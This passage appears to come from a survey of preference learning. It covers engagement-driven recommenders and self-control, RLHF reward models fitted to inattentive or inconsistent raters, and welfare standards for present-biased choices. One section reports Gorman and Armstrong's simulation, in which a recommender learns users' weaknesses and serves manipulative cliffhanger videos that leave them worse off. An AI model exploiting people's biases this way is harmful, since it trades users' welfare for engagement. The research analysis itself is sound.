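A higher p can be better for her, because gripping videos may also be more worthwhile. If v = 2 + p in the same example, the best feed for her has a p of about 0.55 and is worth 6.5. Up to that point, longer sessions mean she is better off. The longest sessions come at a p of about 0.9, where the feed is again worth nothing to her.

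Longer sessions can also be worse for someone with perfect self-control, if the platform takes longer to give her what she came for. She might have to watch several instructional videos when one short one would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the feed with the longest sessions is not the best one for the user, it either has a higher p than the best feed or holds her interest for longer with less valuable videos.

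The model counts only the reflective self's preferences as the user's own, which is disputable. It also leaves out habit, although watching more today may make someone want to watch more tomorrow.

### How much use is unwanted

An experiment suggests that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on social media. For *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements in 2020. An app on each participant's phone recorded the time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

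To measure habit, the researchers offered some participants, chosen at random, $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the others.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set a daily time limit for each app, which took effect the next day. Participants were not paid to set limits, but 89% did, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The gym contracts showed that people sometimes accept commitments they have no use for, but politeness towards researchers would not easily explain a fall in use that lasted 12 weeks. However, the surveys guided participants through setting the limits, and Allcott and colleagues expect the limits would have had less effect without this help.

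Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to both results and estimated that people would use social media for 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction, if they had no self-control problems. This means they used it for about 155 minutes a day and wanted to use it for about 107. A learner that assumed people wanted all 155 minutes would overestimate the time they wanted by 45%.

The limits removed less than half of the unwanted 48 minutes. One likely reason is that participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps, so they didn't realise how strict their limits needed to be. Some could also override a limit as soon as they reached it.

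People differ too much for a learner to correct the problem by subtracting a third from everyone's use. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% said they did not want to change their overall phone use at all.

Habit makes the inference harder still. If a feed led someone to watch more last month, she will tend to watch more this month out of habit, and a learner may mistake the increase for growing interest. Allcott and colleagues concluded in their original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2022), that people themselves pay little attention to how their current use forms habits.

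These estimates come from volunteers in the first year of the pandemic, before short videos took over many feeds, so the share may be different now. They also don't imply that people would be better off without social media. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, and cite estimates that a single platform can be worth $50 billion or more a year to its American users. The payments to use social media less improved well-being by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits improved it by 0.04, which could be due to chance.

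### Trusting one button more than a thousand clicks

A recommender could rely on actions that people take more deliberately. Milli's dissertation does this with rare signals such as pressing "don't show me this". It assumes that pressing the button is strong evidence of whether the user values a post, and uses this evidence to infer what more common actions reveal about what the user values.

Suppose the learner finds that people linger on 40% of the posts they value and 30% of the posts they don't, and that they like 10% of the posts they value and 0.5% of the others. Lingering then multiplies the odds that someone values a post by about 1.3, while a like multiplies them by 20. A ranking based on time would give an hour of lingering a high score, but this learner would barely raise its estimate of how likely the person is to value what they saw.

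Milli applied the method to Twitter, using data from millions of users. The method needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, but only about one button, so nobody has to decide in advance how rational every click and reply is. The evidence that the method works is limited, because Milli checked only qualitatively whether the inferred scores captured what users value. Users are also unlikely to press the button while impulsively enjoying gossip, so the signal may be missing where it would be most useful.

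### Asking before the temptation arrives

Milli also proposes asking people which options they would like to choose from later. This proposal uses a 2001 model by Gul and Pesendorfer in which every option has a value on reflection and a degree of temptation. When the time comes, a person picks the option with the highest sum of the two. If she resists a more tempting option, the effort reduces her utility by the difference in temptation between that option and the one she picks.

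Suppose a science video has a value of 5 and no temptation, while a gossip video has a value of 2 and a temptation of 4. A user who can choose either watches the gossip video, because its value and temptation add up to 6. Someone who felt no temptation and valued the gossip video at 6 would make the same choice, so a learner with data only on their choices can't tell the two users apart.

The two users would choose different menus in the morning for that evening. The first would choose a menu with only the science video, which is worth 5 to her, over a menu with both videos, which is worth 2 because she would end up watching the gossip. The second would want the gossip on her menu.

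With 20 videos there are more than a million possible menus, but a learner doesn't have to query them all. Milli gives a method whose number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to n² log n for n videos, or n log n if an approximate answer is good enough.

The method assumes that people foresee their temptation correctly. Allcott and colleagues' participants were partly naive, so their menus would reveal some of their temptation but probably not all.

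A short delay might help a learner infer the preferences of people who don't plan ahead. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, some participants who reached a limit could extend it only after waiting 2, 5 or 20 minutes. If temptation fades quickly, a choice about what to do in a few minutes should be closer to what someone wants on reflection. A learner could therefore give more weight to an extension that someone waited for than to a video that started automatically.

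### Counting visits instead of minutes

When the app is closed, the impulsive self has no video to react to, so the decision to open it should reveal more about what the reflective self wants. Suppose the value of the user's other plans, W, varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The user in the earlier example would then open the science feed on 95% of days and the gossip feed on 56%.

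| Feed | Videos per visit | Days she visits | Videos per day on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 5.25 | 95% | 5 |
| Gossip | 9 | 56% | 5 |

Her sessions are longer on the gossip feed, but she visits the science feed more often, so her total viewing time is the same for both. Of these three measures, only the number of visits shows that the science feed is better for her.

Agarwal and co-authors built a recommender on this principle in 2024. According to Milli and colleagues, it models when users return in order to judge whether recommendations match their deeper preferences. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a similar model, in which good recommendations make a user visit more often, poor ones make her visit less, and long sessions use up her interest.

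The weakness of this approach is that people also return out of habit. More than 70% of Allcott and colleagues' participants said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, and few of them can have considered their other plans first.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using breaks as a further test. If a feed pauses and asks whether the user wants to continue, someone who still wants more will carry on, while someone who was only hooked has a chance to leave. A feed that loses many people at each pause probably has a high p. Turning on automatic playback is the opposite test. If it increases gossip viewing much more than science viewing, gossip is probably more tempting.

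### Ranking by what people say they want

The most direct alternative to engagement is stated preference, meaning what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues compared the two on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the posts without knowing which list each came from.

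Twitter's engagement ranking showed users posts that were angrier than the most recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the users' political opponents by 0.24. Users felt worse about their opponents after reading these posts. They also did not prefer the political posts selected by the ranking, although Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological one.

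Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the posts each user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have favoured posts that agreed with the user's own politics. So ranking by stated preference might make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. Nobody used this list as an actual feed, and nobody tested what would happen if people used such a feed for months.

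Later evidence on one-sidedness is more reassuring. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults curated their own news feeds, which contained about as much news from the other political side as the comparison feed did. Their feeds also overlapped less with an engagement-maximising ranking than randomly ordered feeds did. If they had been indifferent to whatever drives engagement, the overlap would have been about the same as for random feeds, so they seem to have avoided some of the posts that ranking placed highly.

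How a platform asks people what they want can affect whether they like the resulting feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of people who described the feed they wanted in an interview preferred the result to the baseline, while 29% preferred the baseline. People who used a structured form instead were almost evenly split, with 33% preferring the new feed and 28% the baseline. People may know what they want but be unable to express it as settings.

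### Surveys inside the feed

Large platforms now ask users about individual videos and train models to predict the answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which users rate how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as a true interest, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.8% and increased total engagement by 5.2%.

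Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether engagement and survey answers rise together, and here they did. But asking whether a video matches someone's interests doesn't show whether they have watched too many. In the example, the fourth extra gossip video may match the viewer's interests as well as the first did, even though she wanted to stop four videos ago.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test on a short-video platform, in which a ranking trained on questionnaires improved satisfaction and increased the time people spent in the app. The paper takes the extra time as evidence of "sustained user value". The improved questionnaire answers are evidence of that value, but the extra time adds little, because a more tempting feed would also increase it.

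Meta has also tried asking people directly whether they will come back. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three survey questions in 18 countries, asking users whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Without any survey answers, a model predicted with 78% accuracy whether people would return the next day. Adding answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%, but neither of the other questions made a significant difference.

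This makes it harder to treat return visits as a measure of value. Of the three questions, the one about whether a video was worth the user's time comes closest to asking for her reflective judgment, yet the answers didn't help predict who came back. Perhaps people return for other reasons, or one video says little about whether a whole visit was worthwhile. Asking people about their intentions doesn't solve the problem either, because a smoker can truthfully say that she is very likely to smoke tomorrow even if she wants to quit.

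Bakhshi and colleagues used the predicted answers to adjust a real ranking for 14 days. Visits per user rose by only 0.03%, but "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%, and reports of bad content also fell. They acknowledge that such a short test can't establish long-run value, and that a question about one video doesn't cover the rest of the session.

### A recommender that knows people's weaknesses

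Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that modelling people's biases could make matters worse rather than better, because a system that has learned someone's weaknesses but doesn't share her goals can exploit those weaknesses.

They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get a user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video concern her preferences, such as its genre and story. Another five are tricks, such as cliffhangers, which work better on some people than on others. The chance that she finishes the video is

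exp(−R² − B²)

where R is the distance between the video and her preferences, and B is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100R² to her, compared with zero for doing something else. The tricks therefore make her more likely to watch but are worth nothing to her.

Suppose the recommender has to choose between these two videos.

| Video | R² | B² | Chance she finishes it | Value to her |
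|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.05 | 0.60 | 52% | 5 |
| Cliffhanger | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

It picks the cliffhanger, although she would have been better off doing something else.

Gorman and Armstrong ran the simulation with 150 users. A recommender that had accurate information about users' preferences and weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, and left them with an average reward of about −2.4. When another recommender always chose the video that best matched their preferences, users finished only 46% of the videos, but their average reward was about 3.

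A recommender that started out knowing only the users' preferences offered fairly suitable videos at first, then became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses. One that started out knowing only their weaknesses did the most harm at the beginning and improved somewhat as it learned their preferences. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn values directly than to learn biases and then deduce values from behaviour.

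One objection to learners that infer preferences and biases together, like the one Evans and colleagues built, is that the results can be used to exploit people. A system that has learned that Alice can't walk past a doughnut shop without going in can plan a route that avoids the shop, but an advertiser could use the same information to send her past it.

However, withholding information about people's biases from a recommender doesn't protect them for long. A recommender that learns from engagement can exploit a bias without representing it as one, because it only has to learn which videos people finish. In Gorman and Armstrong's own simulation, a recommender that began with no information about its users succeeded less than 40% of the time at first, but as it learned from what users watched, its choices converged on those of the recommender with full information. Preferences and weaknesses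 enter the formula in the same way, so swapping their labels would not have changed which videos the recommender chose. The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model doesn't even estimate p. It makes its feed more tempting just by keeping whatever changes lengthen sessions.

In the simulation, the recommender's goal mattered more than its knowledge. The recommenders that left users with −2.4 and with 3 both had full information and differed only in what they maximised. A recommender meant to help people also needs some way to tell a preference from a weakness. Otherwise it will keep offering cliffhangers to anyone who finishes them.

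Gorman and Armstrong's warning is more convincing for a system whose goal is still wrong. They expect developers to get the goal right only gradually, by trying out assumptions about what people value and correcting them. During that period, a recommender that already had information about a new user's weaknesses could exploit them from the first video, while one without it would need time to find them.

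## Human comparisons of chatbot answers

Recommenders infer preferences from what people watch, but companies that train chatbots usually ask people directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward function, called a reward model, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Temptation matters less here than in a feed, since few people read chatbot answers compulsively. But raters have limited time, attention and knowledge, so their choices depend on what they notice as well as on what they value.

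### Scores from comparisons

Reward models commonly rely on the 1952 Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and applies the Boltzmann formula to the two scores, with α absorbed into them. The log odds of choosing answer A over answer B are r_A − r_B. If 73% of raters prefer A, the log odds are about 1, and the learner scores A about one point above B. If raters split evenly, the two answers get the same score. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that comparisons determine only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would therefore leave the predicted choices unchanged.

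### Close calls and hidden differences

Raters may split evenly because two answers are about equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that few of them notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates these cases with the formula

log odds = default + m × true difference in value

The true difference is what a rater would judge if she took in everything relevant. The attention multiplier m, which is never negative, measures how strongly that difference affects her choice. The default is any leaning unrelated to the true difference, such as a habit of picking the first answer. The formula is motivated by rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of informing themselves. The multiplier is higher when the evidence is easier to check.

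Suppose two answers about a medicine are equally fluent, but one recommends ten times the safe dose. The table compares this pair with two answers that differ only slightly in clarity, assuming no default.

| Comparison | True difference | m | Log odds | Raters who choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, raters look it up | 4 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| Wrong dose, raters skim | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 55% |
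| Slightly clearer wording | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |

A Bradley-Terry learner treats the last two rows the same way, so training a chatbot on these scores would penalize a dangerous dose no more than a clumsy sentence.

Defaults can make this worse. If the answer with the wrong dose is longer, and raters' preference for longer answers adds 0.5 to its log odds, the log odds favour the wrong answer by 0.3 and 57% of skimming raters choose it. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website that collects votes on chatbot answers, warns that voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that have more emojis, and may give too much weight to how an answer begins.

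### Every majority right, the ranking wrong

Uneven attention can put the scores in the wrong order even when most raters choose correctly in every comparison. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. B and C might solve a problem by the same method, with an obvious slip in C, while A uses a better method that is harder to follow.

| Comparison | True difference | m | Log odds | Raters who choose the better answer |
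|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |

When log odds are this small and each pair gets the same number of votes, fitting the Bradley-Terry model amounts to minimising squared errors. With C's score set to zero and everything measured in tenths, the learner chooses a and b to minimise

(a − b − 1)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 5)²

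The solution is a = 8/3 and b = 10/3, so B ranks above A. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 5, A should beat C by 6, but A leads C by only 1 in the votes. The learner spreads the discrepancy equally over the three comparisons, and B ranks first because its win over C was easy to see. The order is still wrong when the log odds are four times as large, with majorities of 60%, 60% and 88%.

Counting majorities would have ranked these three answers correctly, but developers want scores because a reward model has to evaluate answers that nobody has compared.

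Xing gives a test for whether any set of Bradley-Terry scores could reproduce the votes exactly. Such scores exist if and only if the log odds around every cycle of answers add up to zero. Exact scores would give zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. Here, the cycle from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, so no scores fit exactly. Equal attention, with m = 0.1 throughout, would pass the test, since the total would be 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Some biases also pass. For example, if raters give every long answer the same bonus, the cycles still add up to zero and the bonus becomes part of the score.

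### Why more votes may not help

Votes alone can't separate value, attention and defaults, much as choices alone couldn't separate the smoker's preferences from her biases. Someone could claim that C is the best of the three answers, with a value of 2, that A is the worst, with a value of 0, and that m is 0.1 throughout. Defaults of 0.2 towards A over B, 0.3 towards A over C and 0.6 towards B over C would then produce the same votes. Ruling out defaults would restore the order of the answers, but A's lead over B could still be 1, or 1,000 with a correspondingly smaller m. Xing concludes that a larger neural network or more votes of the same kind would not be enough to solve this problem.

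Even if a learner knows m and there are no defaults, inattention makes votes much less informative. To find out which of two answers is better by an amount Δ, a learner needs a number of votes on the order of

1 / (m²Δ²)

Halving attention therefore roughly quadruples the number of votes required. For the wrong dose, a single vote from a rater who looks it up is right 98% of the time. If raters skim instead, Xing's exact bound implies that a learner needs at least 81 votes to keep its chance of error to 5%, and a simple majority vote would need about 270. If m is zero, no number of votes is enough.

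If raters split evenly on a pair because they aren't paying attention, further votes on it reveal almost nothing about their preferences. This complicates the usual advice to ask about evenly split pairs, where votes are the most informative under the Bradley-Terry model.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied the cycle test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two chatbots. The data contained 57,477 contests between 64 chatbots. After removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 chatbots. Cycles made up 4.2% of the squared log odds, weighted by votes. If a Bradley-Terry model had generated the votes, chance alone would have produced a share of about 2.5%. The share would have reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

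A single score per chatbot probably doesn't describe these votes exactly, but the misfit is small. Xing estimates that using a single score loses only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote after allowing for chance, compared with the one bit in a perfectly unpredictable vote. The evidence for a misfit is also weaker when ties count as half a win for each side, with a 6% probability of the result arising by chance.

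The test also does not show that inattention caused the cycles. Different people asked the chatbots different questions, and combining voters with different tastes can produce cycles even if everyone pays full attention. Cycles were most common for coding questions, at 8.1% compared with 4.5% expected by chance. This fits the inattention explanation because code is hard to check, but the difference could be due to chance, and mathematical questions, which are also hard to check, had no more cycles than expected.

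### Changing the raters instead of the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the choice model, whereas most of the researchers discussed so far tried to make the model fit people. Their participants compared short clips of a van driving around a grid. The van lost one point for each move and 50 for hitting a sheep, and gained one for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. The researchers taught participants these values first, so the researchers knew what participants were supposed to want.

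People might compare clips by either of two rules. One uses only the score so far. The other, called regret, measures how far the driving fell short of the best possible, which depends on where the van ends up. Suppose two vans each make three moves. The first collects two coins and ends eight moves from the destination, while the second collects nothing but ends four moves away. The first has the better score so far, −1 against −3. But if there are no more coins, the second can finish with 43 points and the first with only 41, so the regret rule favours the second. A learner that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret the person's preference.

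The researchers tried showing people the relevant quantity beside each clip, training them to use a rule, and rewording the question. The table shows how often participants' choices agreed with each rule, first without the intervention and then with it.

| Intervention | People per group | Score so far | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% to 75.3% | 55.9% to 75.8% |
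| Training | 10 | 53.7% to 75.5% | 68.8% to 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | 60.0% to 86.3% | 72.9% to 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% to 65.2% | 69.9% to 68.7% |

Showing participants the quantities worked well even without instructions to use them, but it requires knowing the reward function that the learner is trying to find. Rewording the question is much easier. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised agreement with the score rule by about ten points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret.

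The results of the smaller experiments are less certain than they look. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people in the rewording experiment, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. Their tests also count every answer separately, although about 440 answers came from only nine people per group.

Greater agreement with a rule didn't always help the learner either. Training people to use the score so far raised agreement by 22 points, but the learner inferred worse rewards from them than from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame a weakness of the rule. If both clips last three moves, adding two points to every move raises both scores by six and leaves the comparison unchanged. But moving would then earn a point instead of costing one, so the best plan would be to drive around forever.

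### Measuring preferences or shaping them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. This is reasonable in the van game, because the points define what counts as good. No such points exist for a chatbot's answers, so training raters to apply a rule could replace their judgement with the trainer's.

There was some sign of this even in the game. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to use the score so far rated their agreement with the rule 4.2 on average, against 6.3 for people trained to use regret. The first group mostly gave the answers they had been taught, so a learner that took those answers as their own opinions would sometimes be wrong.

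The answers can still be useful if the learner interprets them as answers to the question people were asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that judgements under the score rule show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while judgements under the regret rule show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner could collect both kinds of judgement and keep them separate. It could also check whether the rewards it infers predict what people choose without training.

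In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected. They could no longer see the two answers side by side, so some may have had a real preference and forgotten the text. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a rater's explanation as proof of a settled preference.

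Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether ratings reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. Someone who has to rate a routine greeting may have no opinion and just pick a number, in which case a learner should ignore the rating. Someone who weighs up an unfamiliar moral question on the spot has a partial preference that might change with the wording. Two raters may also disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. Each could answer consistently, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding.

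In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters therefore matters a lot, although the remaining raters were not necessarily right.

### Raters who change their answers

Asking the same question twice can reveal weak preferences. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in features such as life expectancy after the transplant, number of dependent children and past drinking. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons and included the same six cases twice, with the patients and their features rearranged so that people wouldn't recognise them.

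On average, people departed from their usual answer in 6 to 20% of repetitions, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted. A Boltzmann learner can treat some of this inconsistency as noise.

Changes in how people decide are harder to allow for. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models agreed slightly less as more time passed between sessions. They then compared the 153 people whose answers and models were both relatively unstable with the 147 who were relatively stable in both. Learners trained on one person's choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices. No learner can predict a random slip, so some of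 the extra error is unavoidable. But errors for the unstable group tended to increase as the training data got older, which suggests some of these people were changing how they decided.

Whether a learner should follow such a change depends on its cause. Many of the more consistent people came to rely on fewer features. Their later answers are the better guide if they had worked out what mattered most to them, but the earlier ones are better if they had got tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't identify the cause from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

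Ratings of chatbot answers can be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same answers again after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called an answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 comparisons. The researchers therefore tested models only on strong preferences. Leaving out weak preferences makes the data more reliable, but if raters skim, it also removes pairs like the two medicine answers, which had a large difference that few people noticed.

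Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it predicts the rater's choice, so they may not notice when ratings are unreliable. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the choices used for training, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### What response times and gaze can add

How long someone takes to choose between two options can help show how much the options differ. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The researchers had set the angles, so they knew the true difference each time. A single choice showed which bar was probably closer but almost nothing about how much closer it was. Response times gave some information about this, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

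The experiment also shows how much m can vary between people. The same difference in angle changed the log odds six times as much for the most sensitive person as for the least sensitive. Gaze worked more like a default. For a given difference in angle, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real difference. But people may also look longer at an option because they are already about to choose it.

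*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to help infer preferences from comparisons of answers. It assumes that a rater gathers noisy evidence until she has enough to choose one answer, so she decides faster when one is clearly better. In this model, a learner given only choices can't always adapt to a new person's preferences, but one also given response times can.

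Response times help less when raters don't notice the difference between two answers. If nobody recognises the wrong dose, evidence builds up as slowly as it would for two equally good answers. Response times can still help identify skimming, since an even split after four seconds of reading is weaker evidence that two answers are equally good than one after four minutes. Long answers, slow readers and interruptions would all make the times harder to interpret, and judging bars is far simpler than judging medical advice.

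### Systematic error in supervision

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, calls the wider problem systematic human error. Its *Cognitive Science* research agenda attributes this error to raters' individual assumptions, limited attention, cognitive biases, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots. The agenda assumes that an answer has a true quality that people could know in principle, even if not immediately, and that the AI system knows more about the task than its raters do. The first assumption suits the medicine example well but the kidney decisions less well, because people who know all the facts may still disagree about who should come first.

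AISI wants to design a better process around fallible raters. It asks whether developers should give more weight to confident ratings, combine several people's judgements, let raters discuss a case first, give them more time or provide an AI assistant. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues likewise argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the central task is to strengthen human judgements so that they stay reliable as AI systems surpass unaided human expertise.

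Xing's formula gives a rough idea of when these remedies would work. Doubling the time for each comparison halves the number of votes a developer can collect on the same budget, so it helps only if it raises m by more than about 41%. Combining raters' votes removes independent errors but not a shared default, such as a liking for long answers. In the medicine example, where 57% of skimming raters chose the longer answer with the wrong dose, a majority of 101 such raters would choose it about 93% of the time. If each rater had a table of safe doses that raised m to 1, 97% of them would choose correctly even with the same liking for long answers. An AI assistant could serve the same purpose as the table, but AISI also asks whether people would ignore its advice or follow it too readily.

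## Which preference counts when choices conflict: the cafeteria example

Joe takes whichever is at the front of the cafeteria counter, the cream cake or the fruit. Suppose a learner has observed enough of his lunches to predict his choice perfectly from the layout, and now has to arrange the counter or order for him. The impossibility proofs showed that a learner can't separate preferences from biases using choices alone. But even a complete account of how the layout affects Joe wouldn't be enough to determine which of his two choices the learner should follow.

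Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler used this kind of example to argue that a cafeteria manager can't avoid influencing her customers. She can't just give them what they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on where she puts the food. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Sunstein and Thaler want her to make customers better off by their own judgement. They take this to mean giving customers what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

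### Siding with the person who plans ahead

Suppose the cake is worth 10 to Joe when he eats it but reduces his later health by 6, while the fruit is worth 5 and has no later effect. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, he values the cake at 10 − 3 = 7 at the counter. Whichever food is at the front gains 2.5 in appeal. He therefore compares 9.5 for the cake with 5 for the fruit when the cake is at the front, and 7 for the cake with 7.5 for the fruit when the fruit is at the front.

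The long-run standard, which O'Donoghue and Rabin use to judge the welfare of present-biased people, sets β to 1 and treats present bias as an error. The cake is then worth 4 and the fruit 5, so the learner should serve fruit. The standard can also favour the less healthy option. If the cake's later harm to Joe's health were only 4, the cake would be worth 6 and the learner should serve it.

One argument for the standard is that the alternative looks absurd in serious cases. An online outline, *O'Donoghue and Rabin 2003 on paternalism* (2015), quotes their warning that economists "will and should be ignored" if they insist that becoming a heroin addict must be optimal for anyone who chooses it. Another argument is that Joe agrees with the standard almost all the time. When he thinks about a lunch next month, the pleasure and the harm to his health both lie in the future, so β reduces them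 equally and he prefers the fruit. Leaving aside the effect of the display, if someone asked him every day for 30 days about lunch on the thirtieth day, he would choose fruit 29 times and cake once.

This count is less convincing than it looks. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out that one could instead count how often people face each kind of choice. If Joe usually picks his lunch at the counter, that count favours the cake. They add that people may appreciate their needs best when those needs are immediate. Joe can only imagine the cake when he plans a month ahead, so he may give too little weight to how much he will enjoy it.

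People who plan ahead aren't neutral judges either. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack that would arrive a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. This held even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. A learner that relied on Joe's advance choices could therefore infer different preferences depending on when he made them.

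The standard also leaves the display effect to a separate judgement. In *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, O'Donoghue and Rabin propose taxing goods that people over-consume and returning the money to consumers, and suggest "sin licenses" that lead people to decide in advance how much they will consume. A tax that felt like a loss of 3 would cancel Joe's present bias and reduce the cake's value at the counter from 7 to 4. But he would still take the cake if it were at the front, where its appeal would be 6.5.

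The naive gym member in the earlier example gets $38 of value from a visit, but it feels like only $16.70 that evening, so she stays at home if going would take $25 worth of effort. By the long-run standard, she loses $13 by staying at home, and the learner should look for a way to get her to the gym. Someone who favours her preference that evening could reply that she is the one who has to make the effort.

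### Counting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid deciding which of the conflicting choices counts. In their framework, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. They would treat the layout of the counter as an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that can affect a choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. For example, if the learner brings lunch to Joe's desk, the cake tastes the same wherever it was on the counter.

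This rule never overrules a choice the person made in a setting that counts, and it requires no theory of what he truly wants. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule that always respects such choices can settle more cases. They also prove that when biases are small, their rule gives nearly the same answers as ordinary economics, which treats every choice as evidence of what the person prefers.

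However, the rule does not rank cake and fruit for Joe, because he sometimes takes the cake when he could have had fruit and sometimes does the opposite. The learner may therefore serve either. Under this rule, changing only the layout never counts as an improvement or as harm.

Suppose the counter has six dishes whose appeal to Joe, before the effect of the display, is 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Being at the front adds 2.5, so he will take the less appealing of two dishes if it is at the front and they differ by 1 or 2. Nine of the 15 possible pairs differ by that much, so the rule can rank only the other six. If being at the front added just 0.5, the rule could rank all 15.

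Delay makes it even rarer for Bernheim and Rangel's criterion to rank one option above another. The sophisticated wine drinker described earlier opened a bottle worth 6 at once because she didn't trust herself to wait two years, when it would be worth 16. She would have locked it away for two years if she could, since half of 16 is 8, which is more than 6. Bernheim and Rangel count both choices, so neither date is unambiguously better. They show that, for a sophisticated person with present bias, waiting is unambiguously better only if the later reward is still larger after being multiplied by β once for every period of delay. The wine would have to be worth more than 24 in two years, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 24 is 6. If the periods are days and β is 0.95, a reward 30 days away would have to be more than 4.7 times as large as an immediate one.

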